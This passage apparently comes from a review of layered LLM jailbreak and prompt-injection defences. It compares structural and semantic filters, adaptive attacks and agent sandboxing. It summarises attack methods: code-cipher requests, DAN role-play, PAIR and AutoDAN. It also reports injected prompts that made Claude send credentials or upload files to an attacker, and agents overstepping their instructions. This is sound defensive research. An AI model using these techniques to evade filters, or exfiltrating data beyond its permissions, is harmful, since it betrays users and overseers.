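| Structural branch only | 10.8 | 1.6 | 42.3 | 34.2 | 0.4 |
| Semantic branch only | 6.0 | 1.3 | 32.6 | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| Both in one comparator | 4.8 | 2.3 | 32.1 | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| Two branches | 3.3 | 1.9 | 24.9 | 4.9 | 0.1 |

The structural branch helps most against CodeAttack, which hides requests in code and ciphers. With no filter, about 80 percent of the successful attacks came from one category, Python Stack, in which the program rebuilds the request from a queue of pieces. The attack success rate for this category was 96.9 percent with no filter and 34.6 percent with the semantic branch alone. Adding the structural branch to the semantic one lowered the rate to 0.2 percent, the same as with the structural branch alone.

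On the PAIR prompts, the semantic branch provides almost all the protection. An attacking language model wrote these prompts by repeatedly revising a request until it succeeded, and the results are usually fluent. Out of 82 prompts, 37 succeeded with no filter, 28 with only the structural branch, 4 with only the semantic branch, and 4 with both. This makes sense because a fluent request is easy to summarise and rewrite without losing anything.

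The structural branch also seems to do nothing against harmful requests stated plainly. Yin and colleagues don't list its result for the set of 100 such requests, but working back from the averages gives an attack success rate (ASR) of about 5 percent, the same as with no filter. For the four sets of automatically optimised attack prompts, the average ASR was 26.3 percent with no filter, 3.8 percent with the structural branch alone, 1.5 percent with the semantic branch alone and zero with both.

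These results are good evidence that the two branches catch different attacks. They also show how much the benefit depends on the mix of attacks. The structural branch would add little to a service that mostly receives fluent requests but a lot to one that often receives code puzzles.

The CodeAttack averages in the table are inconsistent. With no filter, the five category rates average 24.2 percent, or 30.1 percent without the plainly worded control category, but the paper reports 15.2 percent. The semantic branch's average covers four categories, while the single comparator's covers all five. Averaging the same four categories throughout gives 30.1 percent with no filter, 0.4 percent with the structural branch, 8.7 percent with the semantic branch and 0.05 percent with both. The order stays the same, but the drop from no filter is larger than it would be from the paper's 15.2 percent.

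### The DAN results

DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts, which ask the model to play a character with no rules, were the hardest set for DoubtProbe. Its reported result on them is better than an OR rule could achieve by combining the two branches.

Of the 390 DAN prompts, about 167 succeeded with no filter, 165 with only the structural branch and 127 with only the semantic branch. The structural branch stopped 2 of the successful attacks and the semantic branch stopped 40. Together they could stop at most 42, leaving at least 125 successes, an attack success rate of 32.1 percent. The reported rate for the full system is 24.9 percent, or about 97 successes.

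The most likely explanation is that the full system can make a check that neither branch can make alone. Its semantic branch receives the rewritten request and can block a prompt because the rewriting has softened a harmful aim. When Yin and colleagues removed the structural branch, there was presumably no rewritten request to check. Random variation between runs could also explain part of the difference.

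The published case records raise further doubts about whether the versions ran as described. In one case, the full system's comparator flagged a prompt as harmful, although it had been instructed to ignore safety. The structural branch alone let the same prompt through. In the Python Stack case, a summary table lists the semantic branch as passing the prompt, but the detailed record for that branch ends with "BLOCKED".

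If the DAN result had been 32.1 percent, the full system's average ASR would have been about 4.1 percent instead of 3.3 percent. That is still lower than the semantic branch's 6.0 percent on its own, so the main finding does not depend on the missing explanation.

Some of the remaining DAN failures may come from disagreements about what counts as harmful. One published example is the prompt "How can I target undecided voters using AI-generated political messages?" As printed, it has no role-play or other disguise, and a political campaign could reasonably ask it. The structural branch classified the rewritten version as faithful and the semantic branch detected no clearly forbidden aim, but the judge recorded the answer as a successful attack. A stricter semantic policy would block this prompt along with legitimate ones.

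A more worrying failure came from the PAIR set. The prompt asked for a detailed thriller scene in which a character illegally disposes of "highly sensitive materials" without getting caught. Summarising and rewriting preserved the whole request, and the semantic branch treated the fictional setting as a borderline case, so both branches allowed it. Adding a structural check can't fix a failure like this, because the request has no hidden part for summarising or rewriting to remove.

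### Whether the gain is a fair one

The comparison between the full system and its semantic branch uses different FPRs. The semantic branch refused 1.3 percent of the 1,580 harmless prompts (roughly 21), and the full system refused 1.9 percent (roughly 30). Yin and colleagues could have made the semantic branch's instructions stricter until it also refused about 30, then measured its ASR again. The stricter branch probably still wouldn't match the full system on Python Stack, where the ASR was 34.6 percent for the semantic branch and 0.2 percent for the full system, but it might on other attacks.

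The difference in FPR is also hard to measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled whether each response to a harmless request was a refusal, and its labels matched the human majority on only 89.6 percent of a sample of 400 responses. With that much disagreement, a difference of nine refusals in 1,580 may mean very little.

On harmless prompts, the two branches seem to make many of the same mistakes. If they never refused the same prompt, the full system's FPR would be 1.6 + 1.3 = 2.9 percent. The reported 1.9 percent implies that about 1 percent of prompts were refused by both branches, compared with 0.02 percent if their errors were independent. This overlap keeps the combined FPR down, but it also suggests that the branches have something in common, and the obvious candidate is the model that runs them.

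Using one model for everything is a weakness of the design as well as the experiment. If Qwen does not treat a detail as important, the comparator may not flag its absence, and the semantic branch may not flag it as harmful. In Yang's tests of checks on agents' actions, LLM judges missed many of the same harmful actions, while a judge and a list of rules shared far fewer misses. DoubtProbe's structural branch uses a language model to check form, so its errors may be more like a second judge's than a rule list's.

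The full system has a lower ASR and FPR than one comparator with both sets of rules, but the gaps are small and only weakly support using two separate branches. The difference in FPR is about 6 prompts out of 1,580, and the unexplained DAN result accounts for about half of the difference in average ASR.

The full system also uses four model calls to check a prompt, while the semantic branch alone uses one. These calls run while the protected model is writing its answer, so the measured delay was only 5 percent longer than with no defence. That measurement used five harmless and five harmful prompts, sent one at a time. On a busy server, the extra calls would compete with other users' requests. The experiment also did not test whether four differently worded semantic checks would have worked as well as this combination for about the same compute.

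Comparisons with other defences don't settle the matter either. Goal Prioritization, which instructs the model to put safety before helpfulness, had an ASR of 6.0 percent and an FPR of 5.4 percent. DoubtProbe's semantic branch matched that ASR with an FPR of only 1.3 percent, so much of the full system's lead over outside methods comes from a single well-written prompt. Some of the outside methods may also have been set up badly. Llama Guard 3 led to refusals on 83 percent of the AlpacaEval instructions, although it flagged only one of 339 difficult harmless sentences in Li and Liu's tests. SmoothLLM refused 96 percent of harmless prompts on average, which is far more damage than its designers found.

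### A different model and live attacks

Yin and colleagues repeated the main test with Llama-3.1-70B. They describe this as changing the model that runs the defence, but the results with no filter also changed, so the protected model must have been different too. The table shows attack success rates in the upper rows and false positive rates in the last two, all in percent.

| | Qwen, no filter | Qwen, DoubtProbe | Llama, no filter | Llama, DoubtProbe |
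|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all attacks | 23.7 | 3.3 | 38.7 | 4.4 |
| DAN | 42.8 | 24.9 | 44.6 | 24.4 |
| PAIR | 45.1 | 4.9 | 75.6 | 8.5 |
| Python Stack | 96.9 | 0.2 | 98.5 | 1.7 |
| AlpacaEval (harmless) | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 6.8 |
| OR-Bench (harmless) | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

DoubtProbe still stopped most attacks, and Llama was more vulnerable without it. However, many more ordinary requests were refused. Refusals on AlpacaEval tripled to 6.8 percent, and the average false positive rate rose from 1.9 to 4.6 percent.

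With both models, DoubtProbe refused more of the ordinary instructions than of the suspicious-looking ones, the opposite of what a filter for harmful meaning should do. The structural branch may be responsible, since an ordinary instruction can contain details that the form leaves out. Without results for each branch on Llama, this is only a guess, and it is unclear whether the structural branch still adds anything to the semantic one.

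The abstract reports that the ASR on JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests and attacks, fell from 29.3 to 10.0 percent with Qwen. This could mislead readers comparing DoubtProbe with other defences, because its ASR is at most 4.9 percent on every JailbreakBench set in the detailed results. The 29.3 percent matches the pooled result for every attack except CodeAttack, and that pool includes the DAN prompts from another collection. Those prompts therefore seem to account for almost all of the 10.0 percent.

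All of these attacks were fixed prompts, and most were written without DoubtProbe in mind. In a smaller experiment, Yin and colleagues ran three automated attacks directly against the full system on Qwen, using 100 harmful requests. LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates known jailbreak templates, succeeded on 4 percent of the requests. PAIR succeeded on 10 percent. AutoDAN-GA, which improves a population of prompts by combining and altering the best ones, succeeded on 22 percent.

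The PAIR result depends on which score counts as a successful attack. PAIR scores each answer from 1 to 10, and the official version counts only a 10 as a success. No answer scored 10, so the usual rule would give an ASR of zero. After reading some of the answers, Yin and colleagues decided that those scoring 9 already contained harmful content and counted them too. This was a sensible choice, and it raised the reported ASR of their own system.

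The experiment shows that attackers can still get past DoubtProbe by adapting their prompts to it. It doesn't show whether combining the branches makes this harder, because Yin and colleagues did not run the three attacks against either branch alone or against Qwen with no filter. If AutoDAN-GA also succeeded on 22 percent of requests with only the semantic branch in place, the structural branch would have added no protection against that attack. This is plausible because AutoDAN produces fairly natural text, which a language model should be able to summarise without much loss.

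### Two pipelines whose extra layers caught nothing

In two other studies, the full pipeline caught the same number of attacks as one of its parts. PromptScreen, the layered filter from Rao and colleagues, is built around the word-counting classifier described earlier. They collected 30,937 prompts, about two-thirds of them attacks, and kept more than 2,000 for testing. The best configuration combined the word-counting classifier with a database of stored attacks and two trained classifiers, one for toxic text and one for jailbreaks. It blocked 1,405 of 1,456 attacks.

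The word counter alone blocked 96.50 percent of attacks, which is also 1,405 if both results come from the same test set, as the matching percentages suggest. The database and the pair of classifiers therefore added nothing to the total. By the same calculation, the pair of classifiers blocked 737 attacks with or without the database.

This result is surprising because the pair of classifiers blocked half of all attacks. If their misses were independent of the word counter's, they should have caught about 26 of the 51 attacks that the word counter missed. Catching none would require an almost perfect overlap between the attacks blocked by the classifiers and by the word counter. Alternatively, one of the published tables may contain an error, such as a single-layer result reported as a combined one.

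This configuration blocked all but 51 of the 1,456 attacks, and the protected model, gpt-oss-20b, didn't comply with any of those 51. Rao and colleagues emphasise that no attack succeeded, and at one point they incorrectly describe the configuration as having blocked them all. But gpt-oss-20b rarely complied even when attacks got through. In the configuration without the word counter, only 15 of 719 unblocked attacks succeeded, and at that rate about one success would be expected among 51. The absence of successes is therefore almost no evidence about the effect of the extra layers.

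Another configuration provides some evidence that a structural layer helps. It combined the two classifiers, the database, a Google guard model called ShieldGemma, and YARA, a tool that checks text against written pattern rules. It blocked 957 attacks, 220 more than the classifiers and database. ShieldGemma blocked only 67 attacks on its own, so the YARA rules must have caught at least 153 that the classifiers missed, or about a fifth of all the attacks the classifiers missed.

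Rao and colleagues report no false positive rate for any combination, so the YARA rules might also have blocked many harmless prompts. The word counter alone flagged 13 percent of harmless prompts, and the pair of classifiers flagged 5.5 percent. Together they must flag between 13 and 18.5 percent, before counting any false positives from the database. No published configuration combined the YARA rules with the word counter, the best single layer, so it is unclear whether the rules would add anything to it.

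Prakash, Lind and De La Cruz, in *Hybrid Real-time Framework for Detecting Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested a simpler combination of three layers. The first searches for banned terms and patterns. The second is XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder that they fine-tuned to recognise injections. The third checks whether the protected model's output fits its instructions. They trained the encoder on 546 prompts from a public collection by the company deepset and tested the pipeline on another 116, 60 of which were injections.

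With patterns and the encoder, the pipeline caught 57 of the 60 injections and flagged no harmless prompts. The encoder alone had the same scores at the end of its training, so the patterns had no measurable effect. Adding the output check produced one false positive and caught no additional injections.

The paper's main results table leaves out the fine-tuned encoder but includes the same encoder before fine-tuning, which classified only 44 percent of prompts correctly. Fine-tuning accounts for all of the rise to 97 percent, but readers of the table could easily credit the layers. A basic logistic regression also caught 56 of the injections with no false positives, so these prompts were easy to classify.

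The test was too small to show that patterns are useless. The encoder missed only three attacks, and patterns that catch half of such attacks would still miss all three about one time in eight. The test was even less fair to the output check, because the labels describe only the prompts and can't show whether the check would detect that a model had followed an injected instruction.

### A layered defence for retrieval chatbots

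*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete published set of layer combinations. The system it describes protects a customer-support chatbot that retrieves documents. An input layer checks the user's message against a list of patterns and with a small trained classifier. A context layer labels each piece of text by its source, tells the model which sources to obey, and scans retrieved documents for patterns. An output layer checks the response for leaked instructions, harmful content and departures from the chatbot's usual manner.

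The test set had 284 attacks and 224 harmless questions, and the table gives average percentages for GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

| Layers in use | ASR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 0.0 |
| Input | 44.2 | 5.1 |
| Context | 51.8 | 1.3 |
| Output | 38.6 | 6.7 |
| Input and context | 31.5 | 5.8 |
| Input and output | 26.7 | 6.9 |
| Context and output | 22.4 | 7.4 |
| All three | 11.3 | 4.8 |

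Every added layer reduced the ASR, and the full system reduced it much more than any single layer did. The separate layers reduced it by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 percentage points, which add up to 79.6, while the full system reduced it by 60.1. Ahmed and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual ones.

It is fairer to ask whether each layer let through the same share of attacks regardless of the others. That would give

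$$71.4 \times \frac{44.2}{71.4} \times \frac{51.8}{71.4} \times \frac{38.6}{71.4} \approx 17.3$$

percent. The reported 11.3 percent is lower, which would mean that the layers complement each other. This is plausible, because the input layer never sees the attacks planted in documents and the context layer does.

The change in false positives is harder to explain. Adding the input layer to the other two lowered the false positive rate from 7.4 to 4.8 percent, but an extra layer that can block or alter harmless questions shouldn't reduce how many of them the system blocks or alters. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the context layer removes injections before they reach the output layer, which then raises fewer false alarms. But they measured false positives on harmless questions, which contain no injections to remove. Their explanation also implies that adding the context layer to the output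 layer should reduce false positives, but in the table the rate rises from 6.7 to 7.4 percent.

The dataset may favour the trained classifier in the input layer. Ahmed and colleagues paraphrased each original attack twice before splitting the data into training and test sets, and don't mention keeping paraphrases of the same attack in the same set. The classifier may therefore have trained on close copies of test attacks. It could also have learned to recognise where a prompt came from, because all the harmless questions came from a single question-answering collection. The paper also lists sources for only 2,240 of the 2,840 attacks in the full dataset.

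Even with perfect data, the study couldn't show what a semantic filter adds to a structural one, because the patterns and the trained classifier are both in the input layer and the experiment always switches them on or off together. The output layer mixes fixed rules with comparisons of meaning in the same way. Ahmed and colleagues timed the patterns at 2.1 milliseconds and the classifier at 18.4, so they could probably have measured the recall of each without much extra work. Their table does support checking a retrieval system at several points, since an attack can enter through either the user's message or a document.

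### Adding new detectors to a pattern list

*Beyond Pattern Matching* starts with a structural filter and proposes adding seven techniques borrowed from other fields, four of which exist as working code. One is the sequence-alignment detector described earlier. Another looks for a sudden change in writing style within a document, which might mean someone inserted an instruction. A third becomes stricter with users who repeatedly send prompts that score just below the blocking threshold. The fourth offers an agent fake tools that no legitimate task would need.

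One of the study's tests uses deepset's collection and has the same number of harmless prompts as the test by Prakash and colleagues. If the attacks are also the same 60, the F1 scores imply that the patterns alone caught 1 of them. Adding the alignment detector raised this to 14, with no false positives. This improves on a very weak filter, but a fine-tuned encoder caught 57. The extra false positives on the NotInject sentences, described earlier, also make the alignment detector less attractive for services where people often discuss security.

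The detector for changes in writing style had a perfect F1 score on a synthetic set created for the study. On 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained paraphrased injections, its F1 score was zero because it caught none of the injections. The patterns, the alignment detector and the style detector together caught 22 of the 30 and, judging by their F1 score, flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents. The patterns and the alignment detector presumably caught all 22.

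Only one of the reported experiments directly measures the effect of adding a semantic classifier to this mostly structural system. It used 20 attack prompts altered to be too short for the style detector to analyse, which reduced that detector's recall from 100 percent to zero. The other structural detectors still caught 14 of the prompts, and adding the semantic classifier raised the total to all 20.

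That result suggests that a semantic filter can catch attacks that structural filters miss, but the evidence is limited. The test used only 20 prompts, the reported result doesn't include a false positive rate, and the attacker had altered the prompts to evade only the style detector, not the whole system. The much larger test on 8,276 attacks used the patterns alone, so it can't show whether a semantic filter would catch what they missed.

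### The five comparisons

The table compares the best single layer with the main combination in each study. For *Beyond Pattern Matching*, it uses the test on deepset's prompts.

| Study | Test data | Best single layer | Combination | Does the test isolate the second layer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 3,672 attacks, 1,580 harmless | Semantic branch: ASR 6.0%, FPR 1.3% | ASR 3.3%, FPR 1.9% | Mostly, but the semantic branch also reads the structural branch's output |
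| Rao and colleagues | 1,456 attacks | Word counter: recall 96.5%, FPR 13% | Recall 96.5%, FPR not reported | Yes for the extra classifiers and database, which added nothing; no for the pattern rules |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 284 attacks, 224 harmless | Output layer: ASR 38.6%, FPR 6.7% | ASR 11.3%, FPR 4.8% | No, because patterns and a semantic classifier share a layer |
| Prakash and colleagues | 60 attacks, 56 harmless | Fine-tuned encoder: recall 95%, FPR 0% | Recall 95%, FPR 0% | Yes, but the encoder left only three attacks to catch |
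| *Beyond Pattern Matching* | 60 attacks, 56 harmless | Patterns: recall 2%, FPR 0% | Recall 23%, FPR 0% | Yes, but the added detector is mainly structural |

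## Testing against attackers who adapt

Almost all the comparisons so far used fixed prompts, which attackers wrote without seeing the defence under test. A real attacker whose prompt fails can rewrite it and try again. An adaptive attack copies this process by submitting a prompt, observing how the defence responds, and revising the prompt until one succeeds or the attack's resources run out. To show that a combined filter resists attacks better than a single one, an evaluator has to run such an attack against each filter alone and against the combination, with the same resources each time.

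### Why fixed prompts overstate robustness

A fixed test set contains attacks that worked on earlier systems, and developers often train or tune their defences on similar ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. Against Spotlighting, which marks text that comes from outside sources, the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time.

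Four of the 12 defences were detection filters. The search got past ProtectAI's classifier, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor more than 90 percent of the time, and past PIGuard 71 percent of the time. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes, so a detector that caught them would also flag many harmless notes.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the strongest fixed attack with the strongest adaptive one for each of seven defences. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7 percent for the fixed attacks and 41.8 percent for the adaptive ones. The size of this gap is unreliable because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive ones ran on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable. The paper's explanation for the gap is more useful than the figures. These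 defences check whether retrieved text looks or behaves like an injection, not whether the agent's next action serves the user's task. An attacker can therefore change the wording and keep the goal.

### What the test must hold equal

*AgentSecBench* (2026) points out that a comparison of defences means little if one faces a stronger attack than another. It therefore gives every defence the same fixed text, which rules out attackers who adapt. In an adaptive test the prompts will differ between defences, so the evaluator has to hold the attacker's resources equal instead.

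Security testing usually assumes that the attacker knows the design. Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, a defence that looks for injections by running the agent a second time on a dummy task. Their search for successful attacks worked 76 percent of the time without information about the second run and 95 percent of the time with full details of the defence. An evaluator who describes the semantic filter to the attacker but keeps the structural one secret will make the combination look stronger than it is.

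**Feedback.** In *CoER* (2026), a trained attacker with up to three injections per case had a success rate of 38.75 percent with full feedback and 29.57 percent with none. A combined filter can reveal less than a single filter, since a refusal need not show which layer caused it. If the real service hides this, the evaluator should credit the combination for it, but should also run the test with each layer's verdict visible, in case the attacker finds another way to learn which layer refused.

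Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had 16 cooperating agents make up to 320 prompt injection attempts in each of 100 scenarios against models with no outside filters. Over the first 150 attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 76 percent of scenarios when the attacking agents ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, but in only 34 percent when they ran on the stronger Gemini 4 Argon.

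Gemini 4 Argon resisted all attacks from three weaker Gemini models within 150 attempts. When Argon was also the attacker, resistance fell to 87 percent at 150 attempts and 66 percent at 320. A model's measured robustness can therefore depend heavily on which attacker is used and how many attempts the attacker gets.

Even a strong automated attack can miss weaknesses. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

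The evaluator also needs to run a new search for attack prompts against each system. Prompts optimised against the semantic filter alone will make the combination look stronger than it is, because nobody has tried to get them past the structural filter. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of which jailbreaks to try first, found that rankings based on past success became less reliable once a defence was added.

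*AttriGuard* (2026) is a good model for reporting these conditions. Its attacker receives a description of the defence, a summary of the defence's observable state (such as which tool calls it blocked), and 200 evaluations per case. For a combined filter, the attacker would get 200 evaluations per case against each filter alone and 200 against both together, with all three setups at the same false-positive rate. For agents, the protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also records how much useful work the agent still does, how often it asks for approval, and how much overhead the defence adds.

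### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt has probability *p* of getting past a filter, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts gets past is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The table applies this to the running example, for the semantic filter alone and for two of the overlaps calculated earlier. The last column is 1/*p*, the average number of attempts needed to get one prompt through.

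| Filter | One attempt | Ten attempts | Fifty attempts | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, independent misses | 6% | 46% | 95% | 16.7 |
| Both, partial overlap | 11.25% | 70% | 99.7% | 8.9 |
| Semantic filter alone | 15% | 80% | 99.97% | 6.7 |

The attacker needs 2.5 times as many attempts with the structural filter if the filters' misses are independent, but only a third more if the misses partly overlap. After fifty attempts, all three filters have almost certainly let something through, although the model might still refuse to comply with it.

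These figures are only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent. Some requests are much harder to get through than others. In the extreme case, a filter with a 15 percent miss rate might always pass the same 15 percent of requests and always block the rest, however the attacker words them. Ten attempts at the same request would then be no more likely to succeed than one.

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* shows a milder version of this. The researchers tried published jailbreaks on GPT-5.2 with no added defence, making up to five attempts per request and stopping at the first success. They succeeded on 36 percent of requests at the first attempt, 69 percent within three and 77 percent within five. If every attempt had independently had the same 36 percent chance of success, they would have reached 74 percent within three and 89 percent within five. Part of the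 shortfall arises because the attacks with the best record went first.

Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who uses feedback well can make later attempts more likely to succeed. In Kurakin and colleagues' test of Argon against itself, 13 of the 100 scenarios failed within 150 attempts. At a constant rate, about 26 would have failed by 320 attempts, but 34 did. The higher number fits an attacker who improves with practice, but with only 100 scenarios it could also be chance.

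### Anthropic's single- and multi-attempt figures

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 percent of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If the attempts were independent, a 0.1 percent rate would give 9.5 percent after 100, but the single-attempt figure is rounded too coarsely for the difference to mean much. A true rate of 0.055 percent would also round to 0.1 and give about 5 percent.

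These figures measure the model's own layer of defences, which Anthropic says includes training, system prompts, classifiers and probes. They don't measure a structural filter paired with a semantic one, so they can't show whether the pair works better than either filter alone.

The "adaptive" attacks in these results may not have been adapted to Opus 4.7. The results come from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, run by the security company Gray Swan. According to Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, this benchmark uses attacks collected from a public competition and selected because they worked on several models. If Gray Swan tested Opus 4.7 the same way, the 100 attempts used existing attacks that nobody had revised in response to that model. An attacker who revised them might succeed more often.

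The same system card reports results from Shade, a Gray Swan tool that does adapt its attacks. In a coding environment, with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 0.3 percent for one attempt and 10 percent for 200 attempts.

In more recent figures from another benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0 percent against Opus 5, according to an excerpt published in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

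| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Shade, coding | 0.3% | 10.0% (200) | 45% |
| Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming | 0.1% | 5–6% (100) | 9.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% (15) | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | Indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% (15) | 3.0% |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't show a trend across models. But in every row, the formula overestimates the risk from repeated attempts and the single-attempt rate greatly underestimates it, so a developer who needs to know the risk after 100 attempts has to measure it by running 100 attempts.

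### Do layers raise the attacker's cost?

In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested layered safeguards that had blocked every attempt using an existing attack. The safeguards let through 71 percent of attacks designed for such pipelines. Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of detectors.

Defenders can reply that layers are still worth having if they make new attacks harder to design, because many attackers will give up or look for an easier target. Nasr and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

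It is plausible that adding a structural filter to a semantic one makes adaptive attacks take more attempts, but few studies measure this. An evaluator would run the same adaptive attacker against the structural filter, the semantic filter and the combination, and plot the share of requests that succeed against the number of attempts. If half the requests succeed within 40 attempts against the semantic filter but take 400 against the combination, the structural filter has increased the attempts needed tenfold. If the two curves nearly coincide, it has added almost nothing. The results have to include searches that never succeed, because an average over successful searches alone would leave out the cases where the defence worked best.

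Besides counting attempts, the evaluator should record the attacker's spending on computing and the hours of human work. It also matters whether a successful prompt works on other requests, because an attacker who can reuse one prompt a thousand times only has to find it once. Even if finding it takes ten times the resources, that may not deter them much.

Some of Anthropic's tests come close to this design. In browser tests of Opus 4.5, an attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded in 8.0 percent of attacks without safeguards, 7.6 percent with the old safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones. The improvements included both a better system prompt and a better detection classifier, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of either.

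Results are more mixed for agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, from the Opus 4.5 system card.

| Model and mode | One attempt, no safeguards | One attempt, safeguards | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 200 attempts, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, standard thinking | 0.71 | 0.32 | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 14.2 | 9.1 | 85.7 | 92.9 |

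For Sonnet 4.5, the safeguards blocked about a third of the single attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but made no useful difference against an attacker with 200 attempts. The apparent increase in the 200-attempt success rate, from 85.7 percent without safeguards to 92.9 percent with them, is probably noise. All the 200-attempt figures are multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests there were only 14 scenarios, and a change in one would account for the increase. For the later Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts on a graphical interface from 78.6 to 57.1 percent, which would be a difference of three scenarios out of 14.

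A good single-attempt result can't show that safeguards will hold up against a persistent attacker. VentureBeat reports one such result for Opus 4.8 in coding, a drop from 7.03 to 2.09 percent.

There is even less evidence for structural filters in particular. Alotaibi and Ahmed's search succeeded only somewhat less often against six safeguards together than against the best one alone. Yin and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against DoubtProbe only as a whole.

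### Limiting what a missed prompt can do

Since some attacks will get through, an agent's developer should also limit what the agent can do. Expected harm per attempt is the attack success rate multiplied by the damage from a successful attack. Suppose 6 percent of injections get past the filter and the agent obeys a quarter of those, for a success rate of 1.5 percent. If the agent can transfer 10,000 dollars, the expected loss is 150 dollars per attempt. Capping its total transfers at 100 dollars reduces the expected loss to 1.50 dollars and limits the total loss to 100 dollars, even if the attacker finds a prompt that works every time.

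A semantic filter was unlikely to catch one attack described in Anthropic's account of containing Claude. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to run a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but also told Claude to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the employee had entered the prompt, it looked like a legitimate request to defences that rely on the user's intent. Blocking the outgoing connection, or keeping the credentials where Claude couldn't read them, would have stopped the attack regardless of the prompt's wording.

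Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. A filter that refers doubtful prompts to a person could have the same problem. Anthropic now offers a classifier that approves safer actions automatically, but it misses about 17 percent of the actions in which Claude oversteps its instructions. Anthropic therefore treats it as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and the network.

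Checks in ordinary code can be very effective when the developer knows exactly what to protect. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine defence configurations over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a check on the output in application code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A program can search an answer for a known password much more reliably than it can recognise every harmful answer, so this result doesn't apply to jailbreaks in general.

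Permissions can have gaps too. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, could connect only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's documents to that service using an access key from the attacker's account. The network filter let the files through because the destination was approved. Anthropic fixed this by checking whose key each request carries as well as where it is going.
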